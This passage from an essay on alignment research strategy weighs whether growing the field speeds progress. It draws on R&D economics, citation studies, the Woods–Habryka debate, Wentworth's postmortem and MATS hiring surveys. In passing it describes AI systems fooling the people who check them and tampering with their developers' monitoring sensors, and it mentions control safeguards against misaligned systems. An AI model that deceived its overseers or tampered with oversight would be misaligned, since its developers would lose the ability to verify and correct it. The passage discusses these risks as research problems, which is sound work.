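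However, the more a field splits into separate teams, the more often two of them will do the same work without knowing it. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, simulated a related problem by throwing darts at random at a board of 100 squares, each representing a possible research project. With 100 darts, about 36 on average landed on squares that had already been hit. By the same arithmetic, ten darts hit about 9.6 different squares and 100 darts hit about 63, so ten times the effort covers only 6.6 times as many projects. Researchers can duplicate less work than this if they read each other's papers, or more if they all prefer the same fashionable questions.

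*AgentRxiv* (2025) provides a small measured example, with AI agents in place of people. The agents wrote research papers on how to improve a language model's accuracy on mathematics problems, which started at 70.2%. One laboratory of agents wrote 40 papers and raised accuracy to 78.2%. Three laboratories, working in parallel and sharing their finished papers, wrote 120 papers and raised it to 79.8%. The three laboratories made faster progress in elapsed time, but their total gain was only a fifth larger despite three times as many papers. Human researchers probably differ from one another more than these agents did, so they should duplicate less of each other's work.

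Some duplication is also useful. If two teams independently find that a method for detecting deception works, other researchers have more reason to trust it. Alignment researchers need such checks more than most, because a convincing but wrong result could lead a company to release a dangerous system.

### The case for trying many approaches at once

Economists have long argued that it can make sense to pay for several competing approaches even when only one will be used. In 1961 Richard Nelson illustrated this with an imaginary program to develop a fighter aircraft, an example Scherer retells. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design is good. If so, finishing the aircraft takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months.

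With one prototype, the program costs $90 million and takes 58 months on average. With two prototypes built at the same time, it costs $88 million and takes 51 months. The second prototype more than pays for itself because it often saves the air force from finishing a bad design. A third raises the average cost to about $91 million and cuts the time to 46 months, which is worthwhile if each month saved is worth $1 million.

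Scherer noticed that Nelson had left out a cheaper option. The air force could build one prototype, test it, and start a second only if the first was bad. With up to three prototypes in sequence, the average cost falls to about $80 million, but the average time rises to 66 months. Building prototypes in parallel therefore saves time but costs more, and how many to build at once depends on the cost of delay.

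The same reasoning applies when each approach is a long shot. If each of n independent approaches has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^n. Ten approaches give a 40% chance and 45 give a 90% chance. In 1966, Scherer worked out how to schedule such projects over six periods to reach a 95% chance as cheaply as possible. The best plan starts 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, stopping as soon as one succeeds. It takes 60 projects if none succeeds before the last period, but about 23 on average. A field with plenty of time should therefore start with a few approaches and add more if they fail, while a field with a deadline has to start most of its approaches at once.

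This arithmetic holds only if the approaches are independent, and Scherer warned that they may not be if a single organisation favours certain broad methods. Suppose that every approach relies on the same assumption, for example that a model's internal activity reliably reveals its goals, and that this assumption has a 50% chance of being false. All the approaches fail if it is false, and each has a 10% chance of success if it is true, so each approach's overall chance is still 5%. Ten approaches now give a 33% chance of at least one success, 45 give just under 50%, and no number of additional approaches can raise the chance above 50%.

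Splitting the same 45 approaches between two unrelated assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being true, would raise the chance of success to about 70%. Once a field has tried dozens of approaches that rely on one assumption, it gains far more from adding a few researchers who reject that assumption than from adding hundreds who share it.

The atomic bomb project shows why it can be unwise to choose a single approach early. According to Scherer, American officials initially supported five ways of producing the fissile material, and their ranking of these methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was one of the two favourites in December 1941, but the project abandoned it in 1942.

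Many approaches are less valuable when researchers can't tell which have succeeded, as is often the case in alignment. Suppose that 45 approaches each have a 5% chance of working, and that a fifth of those that fail still pass every available test. On average, about two approaches would work, and nearly nine others would appear to work. A company that picked one of the apparent successes at random would be right about one time in five. More researchers can help with this problem too, but only if some of them develop better tests.

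### Woods and Habryka on whether more people means more ideas

In 2022 Kat Woods, who ran a non-profit that helped people start work on AI safety, debated these questions with Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong. Woods and Amber Dawn Ace had written a post arguing that alignment researchers were too confident of failure. They wrote that two years before Wilbur Wright achieved powered flight, he had thought it was fifty years away, so researchers who felt a solution was distant could be equally wrong.

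Her other argument was that the field had too few researchers. She estimated that about 150 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from about five a decade earlier, and thought it unsurprising that so few people had made so little progress. In most of science, she argued, thousands or tens of thousands of people work for decades for every one who makes a significant breakthrough. She thought a few geniuses would not be enough and that the field probably needed tens of thousands of researchers for several decades.

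Habryka replied that the number of people in a field is a poor guide to its progress. He wrote that a company with a difficult technical problem gives it to its best people and supports them well, and almost never sends 10,000 people to work on it. Many of the researchers he considered most likely to make progress on alignment were already busy dealing with newcomers, and some had told him that their intellectual environment was getting worse.

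He did not think anyone knew how to use 10,000 people on what he called "our current confused models of AI Alignment". He expected such a group to pursue substitutes for progress, as he believed cognitive psychologists had done by concentrating on statistically significant results. He thought that whole field had produced less useful insight than the psychologist Daniel Kahneman alone.

Woods answered that a larger population has more people trying things, which is one reason cities produce more inventions than small towns. Woods thought alignment had surprisingly few research agendas, meaning lines of work that others can join, with a stated problem and method. More people would create more agendas and make it more likely that one of them was right.

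Habryka thought growth usually has the opposite effect. He argued that large groups need conformity to coordinate, and that they become cautious because one member can do more harm to the group than good. He had seen fewer promising new agendas over the previous five years, even as the AI safety community grew a lot. When another reader objected that new research groups were appearing everywhere, he agreed but said almost all their agendas were at least five years old.

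Woods suggested several other explanations. The first people in a field might be unusually talented, newcomers might find it easier to join an existing agenda than to start one, and they might defer to their seniors because of a culture of modesty. Habryka's acquaintances might also have become more pessimistic about alignment in general, so that every new idea looked bad to them. Woods thought it would be very surprising if about 150 researchers were the best number.

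She also had in mind a different kind of growth from the one Habryka was criticising. She imagined 10,000 people spread over hundreds of organisations, with some working alone, so that nobody would have to deal with more colleagues than they do now. She argued that to show this would fail, he would have to show that more start-ups lead to less innovation.

Habryka answered that even separate organisations can end up thinking alike. He argued that more countries and researchers could have tried something new against COVID-19 than in any earlier pandemic, but governments copied one another, and he thought regulators everywhere had blocked useful experiments. Start-ups at least have profit as a rough measure of success, whereas many newcomers to alignment were confused about what the problem was. He thought some of them ended up doing research that made AI more capable and calling it alignment.

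By the end they agreed on more than their opening positions suggested. Habryka accepted that a research field could be structured to grow much larger. Woods accepted that alignment could not yet make good use of 10,000 people and wanted to work out how it could.

Habryka expected rapid growth to reduce innovation even among people already in the field. That would make λ negative, whereas even a low positive λ means that more researchers bring some additional progress. Woods's remark about the best number doesn't address this, because a field can be too small in the long run and still do worse if it grows before it has good ways to judge new work. Her proposal for many small organisations is a better response, since it would remove most of the coordination costs he described, though not the pressure to agree.

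The field has since grown to about 1,000 people, and at least one new agenda has appeared. In late 2023 Redwood Research, a small non-profit, set out the control agenda, which works on safeguards against misaligned systems. This counts against the strongest version of Habryka's claim. But Redwood already existed when he and Woods debated, so a small group may have had a good idea while the field happened to be growing.

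### Evidence from other sciences

Johan Chu and James Evans tested something close to Habryka's prediction in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. The more papers a field published per year, the greater the share of its citations that went to papers that were already famous. When electrical engineers published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the share was 16.7%. New papers in large fields were also less likely to become widely cited or to draw attention away from older work.

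Chu and Evans suggested that people who face too many papers fall back on well-known ones. That fits Habryka's worry about conformity, but citations measure attention, and a field can make steady progress while citing the same famous papers. Chu and Evans's study is also observational, so other changes as the fields grew could explain part of the pattern.

*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019) also supports Woods's preference for small organisations. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They gave a paper a high disruption score if later authors cited it without citing the older work it had built on, which suggests that it had replaced that work. As teams grew from one person to 50, their papers' disruption scores fell by about 70 percentiles. Single authors wrote highly cited papers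 about as often as teams of five did, but were 72% more likely to write highly disruptive ones.

The pattern remained when Wu, Wang and Evans compared papers by the same person in teams of different sizes, so it isn't just that original people prefer to work alone. But people may choose small teams for their more unusual ideas, in which case shrinking a team would not make its ideas more original. A paper with a long reference list is also more likely to lose points on the score, because later authors who cite the paper have more chances to cite one of its references too.

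These results concern team size, while Chu and Evans studied field size. A field can grow tenfold without any of its teams getting larger. Large teams are also useful, since Wu, Wang and Evans found that they tend to develop existing ideas, and good ideas need developing.

Neither study shows what happens when trained researchers suddenly join a field. George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied such a case in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). Soviet mathematicians had worked largely apart from Western ones and concentrated on different topics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than a thousand of them emigrated, many to the United States. Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians whose topics overlapped heavily with Soviet work to those whose topics did not, before and after the newcomers arrived.

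Compared with the other Americans, those with the most overlap published less than before. They were also more likely to move to a less prestigious university or stop publishing, and less likely to write an exceptionally influential paper. The newcomers' own work made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the newcomers had greatly increased the total output of American mathematics. This is close to what we would expect if λ were zero, even though many of the newcomers were excellent.

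This is probably because the number of university posts and the space in journals had barely grown. Newcomers could take posts that Americans would otherwise have had, but could not easily create new ones. Publication counts are also an imperfect measure of ideas, so mathematics may have gained more from the contact between the two traditions than the totals reflect.

*German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) found a much better outcome after chemists fled Nazi Germany for the United States. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' areas of chemistry, compared with other areas. Most of the increase came from inventors who were new to those areas, rather than from established ones who became more productive. The American chemical industry could employ these people, whereas university mathematics had few posts.

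### What carries over to a young field

Alignment is closer to chemistry than to mathematics in one respect, because a donor or company that wants more researchers usually pays for new posts. But hiring does not by itself add computing power or increase the attention available from experienced supervisors. If these stay fixed, newcomers will compete for them much as the mathematicians competed for university posts. Spending money only on salaries would then bring less progress than dividing it between salaries and computing.

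The findings on large fields apply less directly to alignment. If 1,000 alignment researchers each published three papers a year, the field would produce 3,000, far fewer than electrical engineering did at the lower end of Chu and Evans's comparison. A newcomer can still read most of the important work on a single topic. But many alignment researchers know each other, depend on a few funders and use the same online forums, so they could come to share a false assumption long before the field becomes large.

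A young field should also have more untried directions, which reduces the chance that two teams will pick the same one. In Scherer's dartboard, 100 darts hit about 95 different squares on a board of 1,000, compared with 63 on a board of 100. Newcomers only get this benefit if they spread out, and Habryka complained that they joined existing agendas.

If the field grows from 1,000 researchers to 4,000, a reasonable guess for λ is between 0.4 and 0.75, which would make progress 1.7 to 2.8 times as fast. The lower value is roughly that for chess software, and the higher is the one Bloom and colleagues used as a check. The upper end is more plausible if the new people form small teams with different assumptions and have enough computing power, and the lower end if most of them join the largest existing agendas. This range also assumes that the newcomers are as able as the current researchers,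 although researchers differ a great deal in what they contribute.

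## How much of the progress comes from a few people

An average return per researcher can be misleading if a few researchers produce most of the progress. Hobbhahn had heard people argue that ability in AI safety follows a power law, meaning that a few people are far more able than everyone else. On this view, those few will produce most of the value whatever the field does, so the field can stay small or grow slowly as long as they have jobs.

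The argument assumes first that contributions are very unequal, and second that the top contributors are already in the field or that employers can recognise them when they apply. Nearly all the published evidence concerns the first assumption, but without the second, inequality is a reason to grow the field. If one newcomer in a thousand will contribute as much as hundreds of others and nobody can tell which one, the field should take in thousands.

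### How unevenly scientists publish

In 1926 Alfred Lotka, a statistician, counted how many papers each chemist had in ten years of *Chemical Abstracts*, an index of the chemical literature. He did the same for physicists, using a chronology of important work in physics. *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977) reports that Lotka found the number of people with n contributions was about 1/n² of the number with one, a pattern that became known as Lotka's law. For every 100 chemists with one paper, 25 would have two, 11 would have three and one would have ten. About 60% of all contributors had only one.

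Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, reanalyzed Lotka's data on 6,891 chemists and estimated an exponent of 1.97, close to Lotka's 2. A curve that falls faster at high paper counts fitted the data better. On that curve, the 6% of chemists with ten or more papers wrote about 45% of all the papers.

The law describes how many papers people publish, and ability is only one possible cause of the differences. Price's *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* describes how the same kind of inequality arises when earlier successes make later ones more likely. Suppose two equally able researchers start with one success each, and each new success goes to one of them with a probability proportional to the successes they already have. After many rounds, there is an even chance that one of them has at least three quarters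 of the total. In real science, an early success can bring a grant, a better post and good students, all of which improve the chances of another success.

Paper counts can also understate how unequal researchers' contributions are. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem adds very little to a count of mathematics papers. The counts would be even less reliable in alignment, because researchers publish some of their work as forum posts and companies keep some of it private.

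### Whose work other scientists use

In *The Revolt of the Masses*, the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science had progressed largely through the work of "men astoundingly mediocre". The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole used his name for the belief that many modest discoveries prepare the way for great ones, and tested it in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972). They reasoned that if the belief were true, physicists should often cite the work of ordinary colleagues.

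The Coles examined citations among university physicists and concluded that later discoveries were based on the work of a relatively small number of them. Even physicists who wrote minor papers relied disproportionately on eminent scientists. Dixon (1972) reported some of the Coles' figures in *Shoddy research*, published in the British magazine the *Spectator*. Of the papers that *Physical Review* published in 1962, 80% received four citations or fewer in the 1966 citation index, and 47% received one or none. Dixon asked why governments should not reduce the number of scientists if only a minority were productive.

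Those figures cover citations in a single year, so a paper with one citation in 1966 might have had ten over a decade. Citations also omit many kinds of help that a physicist may depend on, such as a technician's apparatus, a colleague's criticism or a failed experiment that nobody wrote up.

In *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, Hoerman and Nowicke (1995) traced wrong page numbers and an altered quotation from Ortega's book through later research on the Ortega hypothesis. They inferred that some authors had copied the reference without looking at the book. Such copying gives well-known works citations that do not reflect real influence. Hoerman and Nowicke also thought that the Coles had misread Ortega as contrasting great scientists with mediocre ones. Ortega considered all modern scientists mediocre because they were narrow specialists.

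A much larger test gave a result similar to the Coles'. Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, examined about 870,000 papers from 2003 and their nearly 10 million references to papers published since 1996. They ranked both the citing and the cited papers by how many citations each received. In all four broad fields they studied, papers in the top 1% cited other top papers more often than less-cited papers did.

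To check whether authors were just citing papers that were already famous, Bornmann and colleagues looked separately at references to papers from 2002, which were too new for anyone to know how often others would cite them. The pattern was almost the same for these references.

The differences were large in the life and health sciences but much smaller in the physical sciences, which included computer science. There, fewer than 20% of all references went to papers in the top 1%. Bornmann and colleagues noted that even the most successful papers cited a fair amount of middling work, and that nobody knows whether those papers could have been written without it.

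These studies support the premise that influence is very unequal, but that alone does not justify Dixon's proposal. The eminent physicists came from a large profession, and citations cannot show whether a profession half the size would have included the same people.

### What collaborators lose when a leading scientist dies

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studies how much leading scientists contribute to other people's research by looking at what happens to collaborators when a leading scientist dies suddenly. Comparing scientists who have famous collaborators with those who don't is little help, because famous scientists choose able collaborators. Sudden deaths avoid this problem because they have nothing to do with how well the collaborators were doing.

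Azoulay and colleagues began with 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, chosen for large grants, many citations or patents, membership of the National Academy of Sciences, or early awards. Of these, 112 had died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. The team identified 5,267 medical-school faculty members who had coauthored papers with those 112. They matched almost all of these coauthors with similar scientists whose own famous coauthor had lived, and compared how much the two groups published before and after the death. They gave more weight to papers in highly cited journals.

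The bereaved coauthors' output fell by about 8% relative to the others, or about 5% excluding papers they had written with the dead scientist. The effect took three or four years to become clear and showed no sign of fading.

Azoulay and colleagues then looked for the cause. The closest and most recent collaborators did not clearly lose more than others, which suggests that the main loss was not a partner's skills. Whether the dead scientist had sat on grant panels made no difference, which suggests that the cause was not lost access to money. Coauthors who worked on the most similar topics did lose more, over 12% compared with about 6% for the rest. The loss also appeared larger when the dead scientist's work was especially well cited, though that difference was only borderline significant. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas, but cautioned that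 they could not rule out other kinds of influence, such as the scientist's influence on journal editors.

The average star in the study had 47 coauthors. If each lost 5 to 8% of their output, together they lost the work of two to four coauthors, on top of what the star would have produced. This is a lot for one person, but the coauthors kept more than 90% of their output, so most of their work had not depended on the star.

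The death of a star scientist can also open a field to other people. Azoulay and Graff Zivin found in later work that scientists from outside the field contributed more to it after the star died, and that these contributions were unusually likely to be highly cited. Outsiders seemed reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive. In a small field such as alignment, a few respected people influence what everyone else works on, and they may speed up the work of those who share their ideas and discourage those who do not.

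### What growth does to the best researcher

How much a larger field gains from differences in researchers' productivity depends on who joins. Suppose newcomers and existing researchers have the same distribution of productivity, a Pareto distribution (a standard form of power law) with an exponent of 2. The share of researchers who are more than x times as productive as the least productive one is then 1/x². In a field of 1,000, we would expect one person to be more than about 32 times as productive as the least productive, since 1,000/32² is about 1. In a field of 10,000, we would expect one person to be more than 100 times as productive. The best researcher in the larger field would therefore be about 3.2 times as productive as the best in the smaller one.

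That result assumes newcomers come from the same distribution as the people already in the field. The table shows what happens when a field grows from 1,000 to 10,000 people and the newcomers come from a different distribution.

| Newcomers, compared with present researchers | Productivity of the best researcher | Total output | Chance that the best researcher is a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally productive on average | 3.2 times | 10 times | 90% |
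| Half as productive | 1.8 times | 5.5 times | 69% |
| A quarter as productive | 1.25 times | 3.25 times | 36% |
| All less able than every present researcher | no change | 3.2 times | 0% |

The bottom row uses the assumption behind the case for staying small, that the 1,000 people who joined first are the most able tenth of the eventual 10,000. Growth then adds no one better than the best researcher already in the field. Total output still triples, because with an exponent of 2 the most able tenth do only about 32% of the work. Staying small is justified only if progress also depends on a single outstanding contribution and ordinary ones do not add up. If progress did work that way but newcomers were as able as everyone else, the best contribution would grow as the square root of the field's size, which corresponds to a returns exponent (λ) of 0.5.

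Nobody has measured whether the most capable alignment researchers joined first. The early recruits took up the problem before it was respectable, which may have favored independent thinkers. But they came from the few people who had heard of the problem and could take the risk. Hobbhahn pointed out in 2023 that independent research, one of the few ways to enter the field, deterred almost anyone with a family or an established career. Since then the problem has become far better known, and AI companies pay well for work on it. Some of the most capable potential researchers have therefore probably joined recently or not yet joined. This makes one of the middle rows seem more plausible than the top or bottom row.

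### Hobbhahn's replies to the power-law argument

Hobbhahn gave four reasons for growing the field even if a few people produce most of the value. The first was that 100 to 500 people were probably too few for a problem of this size. He based this on a comparison with the Manhattan Project and Apollo, but their total workforces are a poor guide to how many researchers alignment needs. The field has also about doubled since then, which somewhat weakens his argument.

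One can also test Hobbhahn's reply without those comparisons. If each independent approach has a 5% chance of success, as in the earlier example, a field needs 45 approaches for a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. If only the most able 1% of researchers can lead an approach, a field of 1,000 has ten leaders. If newcomers are as able as present researchers, the field would have to grow to 4,500 to have 45 leaders. If newcomers are half as productive on average, only 0.25% of them will reach the same standard, and the field would need 14,000 newcomers to find the other 35 leaders. The reply therefore holds under these assumptions, but the number of people needed depends heavily on how able the newcomers are.

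He also argued that a power law has no natural cutoff. It looks the same at every scale, so someone who uses it to defend a field of 500 researchers could equally defend one of 10,000 or a million. This is a good objection to treating the present size as special, but it does not show that growth is worthwhile, since each tenfold increase costs ten times as much and, in the example above, makes the best researcher only 3.2 times as good.

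Real distributions may also have a cutoff. With Lotka's exponent of 2, the number of chemists with exactly n papers falls as 1/n², so the number with more than n falls roughly as 1/n. This is far more unequal than the Pareto example. If that pattern continued indefinitely, having ten times as many chemists would multiply the most prolific chemist's paper count by about 11. On the curve Smolinsky preferred, very high counts are much rarer, and the same increase in chemists would multiply the top count by only about 1.6.

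Neither curve describes the top of Lotka's data well. The most prolific chemist had 346 papers. The plain power law predicts about 15 chemists with at least that many, while the curve with a cutoff gives about a 1% chance of finding even one. Data on almost 7,000 chemists can't settle how the very best compare with everyone else, so data on a few hundred alignment researchers can't either. Hobbhahn's opponents have no firmer basis for their power law than he has for extending it.

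His strongest argument against the second premise is that nobody can reliably predict who will have the most impact. The University of Pennsylvania, for example, demoted Katalin Karikó in 1995 after she had repeatedly failed to win grants, and BioNTech's vaccine later relied on her research. He wanted the field to give many people a chance, and expected the best of them to gather in the same organisations once their work had shown how good they were. Azoulay and colleagues could identify their stars mostly because those scientists already had long records of achievement, and there isn't time in a young field to wait for such records.

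Single cases prove little, and selection can be useful without being perfect. If 1,000 people apply and ten are exceptional, an employer who accepts six of the ten and 10% of the others hires 105 people. With a lower bar, the employer might accept eight of the ten and 25% of the others, or about 256 people. Each additional exceptional researcher then requires about 75 more hires, who would cost $7.5 million to $22.5 million a year at Hobbhahn's $100,000 to $300,000 per person. This would be a bargain for someone who finds a way to align advanced AI systems but expensive for someone who is merely very good, although the other hires would do useful work too.

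Finally, Hobbhahn argued that outstanding researchers achieve more with a team, so adding people helps as long as they meet a certain standard. The study of sudden deaths gives this only indirect support, because it measured what coauthors gain from a star, not the reverse. Supervising a team also takes time. If a researcher is ten times as productive as her assistant and spends more than a tenth of her week supervising him, she gives up more work than he would produce alone.

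An assistant is worth having if he frees more of a researcher's time than he takes. A researcher who spends half her week writing code and running experiments could nearly double the time she has for new ideas by handing that work to someone who needs little supervision. She would gain much less if she already spent most of her time working out what to test, because that work is harder to hand over.

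## The proposed split between theorists and engineers

A single researcher can divide the work by handing her programming to an assistant. AI companies and non-profits make the same choice for whole teams when they decide what kind of person to hire next. People who disagree about the right mix of theorists and engineers usually disagree about what is holding alignment back. In 2021 Andy Jones, who worked at Anthropic, wrote that a shortage of engineers was limiting the company's safety work.

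He traced the shortage to a change in what researchers could study. Until OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, people who worried about advanced AI could do little more than predict what might go wrong. GPT-3 was capable enough to show early versions of some of the problems they expected, so they could start running experiments.

Andy Jones thought engineers had to be involved in research from the start. Many engineers imagined that a researcher would write a rough prototype and an engineer would then tidy it up, but he thought this was out of date because prototypes themselves had come to need serious engineering. A large language model runs on many computers at once, and testing even a crude idea on one can take a great deal of custom software. Anthropic therefore drew no hard line between the two roles.

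This is good evidence about Anthropic in 2021, a new company whose founders already had more ideas than they could test, but weaker evidence about the whole field. It also doesn't show whether the experiments held up by a lack of engineers were the most important ones.

### Wentworth on what the field rewards

John Wentworth, who works mainly on the theory of alignment, once hoped the field would settle on shared problems and methods and then progress much faster. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), which he called a postmortem, he wrote that it had partly done so, but had settled on problems that are easy to work on rather than those most likely to decide whether humanity survives. He compared most alignment researchers to the drunk in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

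To explain how this could happen, Wentworth imagined two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI system to report what it knows even when it could fool the people checking it. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical work on AI policy. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge find the truth. After a few months he has some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

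Wentworth doesn't think Bob has made progress on any problem that is likely to matter. But anyone can see that Bob has produced something, even though it is hard to measure how much his work improves humanity's chances. If the same thing happens to hundreds of newcomers, most of those who stay will be working on easier problems, even if nobody intended this.

The effect can be strong. Suppose 50 newcomers choose a hard problem each year and 50 choose an easier one. If 90% of the people on the easier problem stay from one year to the next, but only 30% of those on the hard problem do, the field will eventually have about 500 people on the easier problem and 71 on the hard one. Only one researcher in eight will then be working on the hard problem, even though half of all newcomers chose it.

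The numbers would be the same if the hard problem were impossible for now and people were right to leave it. Wentworth accepts that this process could produce a field focused on easy problems even if those were the right ones to work on. So the mix of people in the field can't show whether he is right about which problems matter.

He also thinks many people turn away from hard problems before properly trying to solve them. His third imaginary newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors its developers use to check on it. She briefly wonders how anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies this, for example by saying that the easier version will still be useful or that future AI systems will handle the rest.

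Companies may select theories in a similar way. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to build powerful AI first but also needs a safety strategy. One respected thinker tells him that alignment is so hard that racing is reckless, while another has a theory that could just about justify continuing. The executive adopts a version of the second theory, and his company's safety staff then work within it.

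Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, whether or not they have the degree. He has met such people at a theory conference and thinks they tend to see ways to approach the hard problems where others see none. He would also like them to form a community largely separate from the current field, so that they don't absorb its priorities.

Wentworth's complaint is about which problems researchers choose, not whether they do theory or engineering. Bob could be a theorist, and Wentworth says that people other than theorists also make progress on hard problems. But if Wentworth is right, six engineers hired to help Bob would mostly produce more work of the wrong kind, while six hired to help Alice would achieve nothing until she had something for them to build.

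### The replies to Wentworth

One reader replied that alignment could succeed even if most of its research were useless, and compared it to research on making AI more capable. The reader thought at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, contributed nothing to general AI, yet AI was advancing alarmingly fast. Some language specialists had dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matchers that brought real understanding no closer, but that view became much harder to defend as the networks improved.

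Wentworth did not object to a field in which 90% of the work is worthless, but he worried that in alignment the worthless work was also the work that other people copied. The reader answered that capabilities research had been similar, since many academics had ignored or disliked some of the papers that later proved most important, including those on GPT-2.

Wentworth and the reader agreed about interpretability. Wentworth said it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. He rejected most of the reader's other examples, including research on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, as basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than humans. Since interpretability needs a lot of engineering, even Wentworth's view leaves room for many engineers.

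Another reader thought that Wentworth and others who shared his worries kept repeating one general objection without applying it to particular papers. In this reader's experience, researchers were often willing to discuss how their work might fail, and some would change direction if someone explained the problem in terms of their own project. Wentworth expected such discussions to help almost nobody do more useful research. He thought that people attracted to some agendas would need to think entirely differently.

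A third reader suspected that most researchers go wrong because they never ask what a solution would require, and that far fewer do so because they avoid hard problems. This reader had met very able people who worked on unhelpful problems because they had never asked that question. If this reader is right, recruiting physicists would help less than Wentworth expects, because skill at solving hard problems is only loosely related to skill at choosing which problems to work on.

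Someone else thought the field as it stood in 2024 would eventually solve the real problems by starting with the easy ones and building on them, but would take a very long time. On this view, the value of engineering-led research depends partly on how soon dangerous systems arrive.

Wentworth's account of Alice and Bob is plausible, but his evidence is personal experience. A training program could test it by recording which problems its participants chose and how many were still working on them two years later. It would also have to record why the others stopped, because only some of them would have given up on a hard problem for lack of visible results.

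### MATS's three types of researcher

In early 2024, staff at the training program MATS put the question to employers, interviewing 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. yams (an online name), Carson Jones and colleagues published the results that year as *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. They had set out to check the common claim that AI safety mainly lacked research leaders, and found it only partly true.

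They sorted people into three types. *Connectors* are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments and often start new research agendas. Most can also run experiments, which they choose based on their own theories. *Iterators* are strong experimenters who get results quickly and use each one to choose the next test. *Amplifiers* know enough to help with the research but contribute most by managing people and projects or by communicating.

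Iterators do more than carry out instructions, and some are also theorists. One of yams and colleagues' examples is Chris Olah, who helped found modern interpretability and whose ideas many other people now work on. The demand for Iterators is therefore partly a demand for people who do both engineering and theory.

What employers wanted depended on how large they were and what they already had:

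| Kind of organisation | Wanted most | Wanted next | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers | They had a large backlog of experiments |
| Technical organisations with under 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers | The founder already supplied the ideas |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators | They needed more people to manage staff and projects |
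| Independent research, according to its funders | Iterators | Connectors | Funders preferred work on existing directions |

Universities also wanted Iterators most, though they valued Connectors more than companies and small organisations did. Someone from Anthropic's interpretability team commented that the team's most important vacancy was for managers and that research engineers mattered more than the report suggested.

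Few employers wanted more Connectors, although most would have made an exception for an experienced one with a record of good ideas. One interviewee said plenty of people offered big ideas, but many weren't very good. yams and colleagues thought the field might be attracting too many inexperienced Connectors for the jobs and funding available.

### What had changed by late 2025

MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Technical organisations still wanted Iterators most, and they also wanted more Amplifiers. Most of them expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, because they thought AI systems would take over more of the routine experimental work. MATS recorded impressions and did not count the open posts of each kind, and the interviewees' predictions could easily be wrong. The people interviewed in 2024 had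 not agreed on what the field would need later.

A MATS employee added in a comment that companies were increasingly looking for people who combined the Connector and Iterator roles, or at least Iterators with exceptional research taste. Research taste is the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worthwhile before the results are in.

The 2025 interviews also found that the leading AI companies separate safety research from implementation. Researchers try out new ideas, and implementation staff build the successful ones into products. The implementation staff must ensure, for example, that a change that makes a model refuse dangerous requests more often doesn't make it worse at programming or following ordinary instructions. Companies usually fill these posts with their own engineers because the work requires long experience with large commercial software.

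MATS's division is compatible with Andy Jones's statement that Anthropic drew no hard line, because he was writing about the line between people who design experiments and people who build them. Both would mostly count as researchers in MATS's division. A company can let those two roles overlap and still keep a separate group of engineers to change its products. Headcounts that combine all of a company's safety engineers will therefore overstate how many are available to test new ideas.

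### What employers want and what the field needs

A reader of the 2024 findings compared asking existing organisations how many Connectors they want to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Each small organisation had usually formed around one Connector's ideas, so it had little need for another Connector with different ideas.

If 60 such organisations each had a founder who wanted to hire ten Iterators, a survey would find 600 vacancies for Iterators and none for Connectors. Another good Connector who started a similar organisation would create eleven posts, including their own, but the survey wouldn't count them because the organisation doesn't exist yet. yams replied that the report's limited coverage of the people needed to start new organisations was deliberate.

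Employers also have less reason than the field as a whole to pay for a new agenda. Once a researcher publishes an idea, anyone can use it, so much of the benefit goes to groups that never paid her salary, whereas a good programmer mostly helps her own team. In its 2025 interviews, MATS found strong demand for people to work on established agendas, but it suggested that training people to set new ones might do more for the field.

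Funders are a partial check on this argument, because they look across many organisations and don't need to protect a founder's plan. They too preferred proposals within a few existing directions to a large number of speculative new ones, which suggests that employers' self-interest isn't the only reason for the low demand for Connectors. But funders need some way to judge results, so Wentworth's explanation could apply to them as much as to employers.

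The samples also favoured experimental research, because yams and colleagues mostly put their questions about what it needs to people who had already chosen it. They focused on research into current AI methods and their likely successors, and said there were few openings for purely theoretical researchers.

The field may have too many people who want to set agendas but too few who can do it well. A program that trained 100 more people to propose agendas would probably add to the surplus. Supporting five people who have already had good ideas could be worth far more than the job market suggests. This is consistent with some employers having no vacancies for Connectors but being willing to make an exception for one with a strong record.

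### How many engineers keep a theorist's ideas moving

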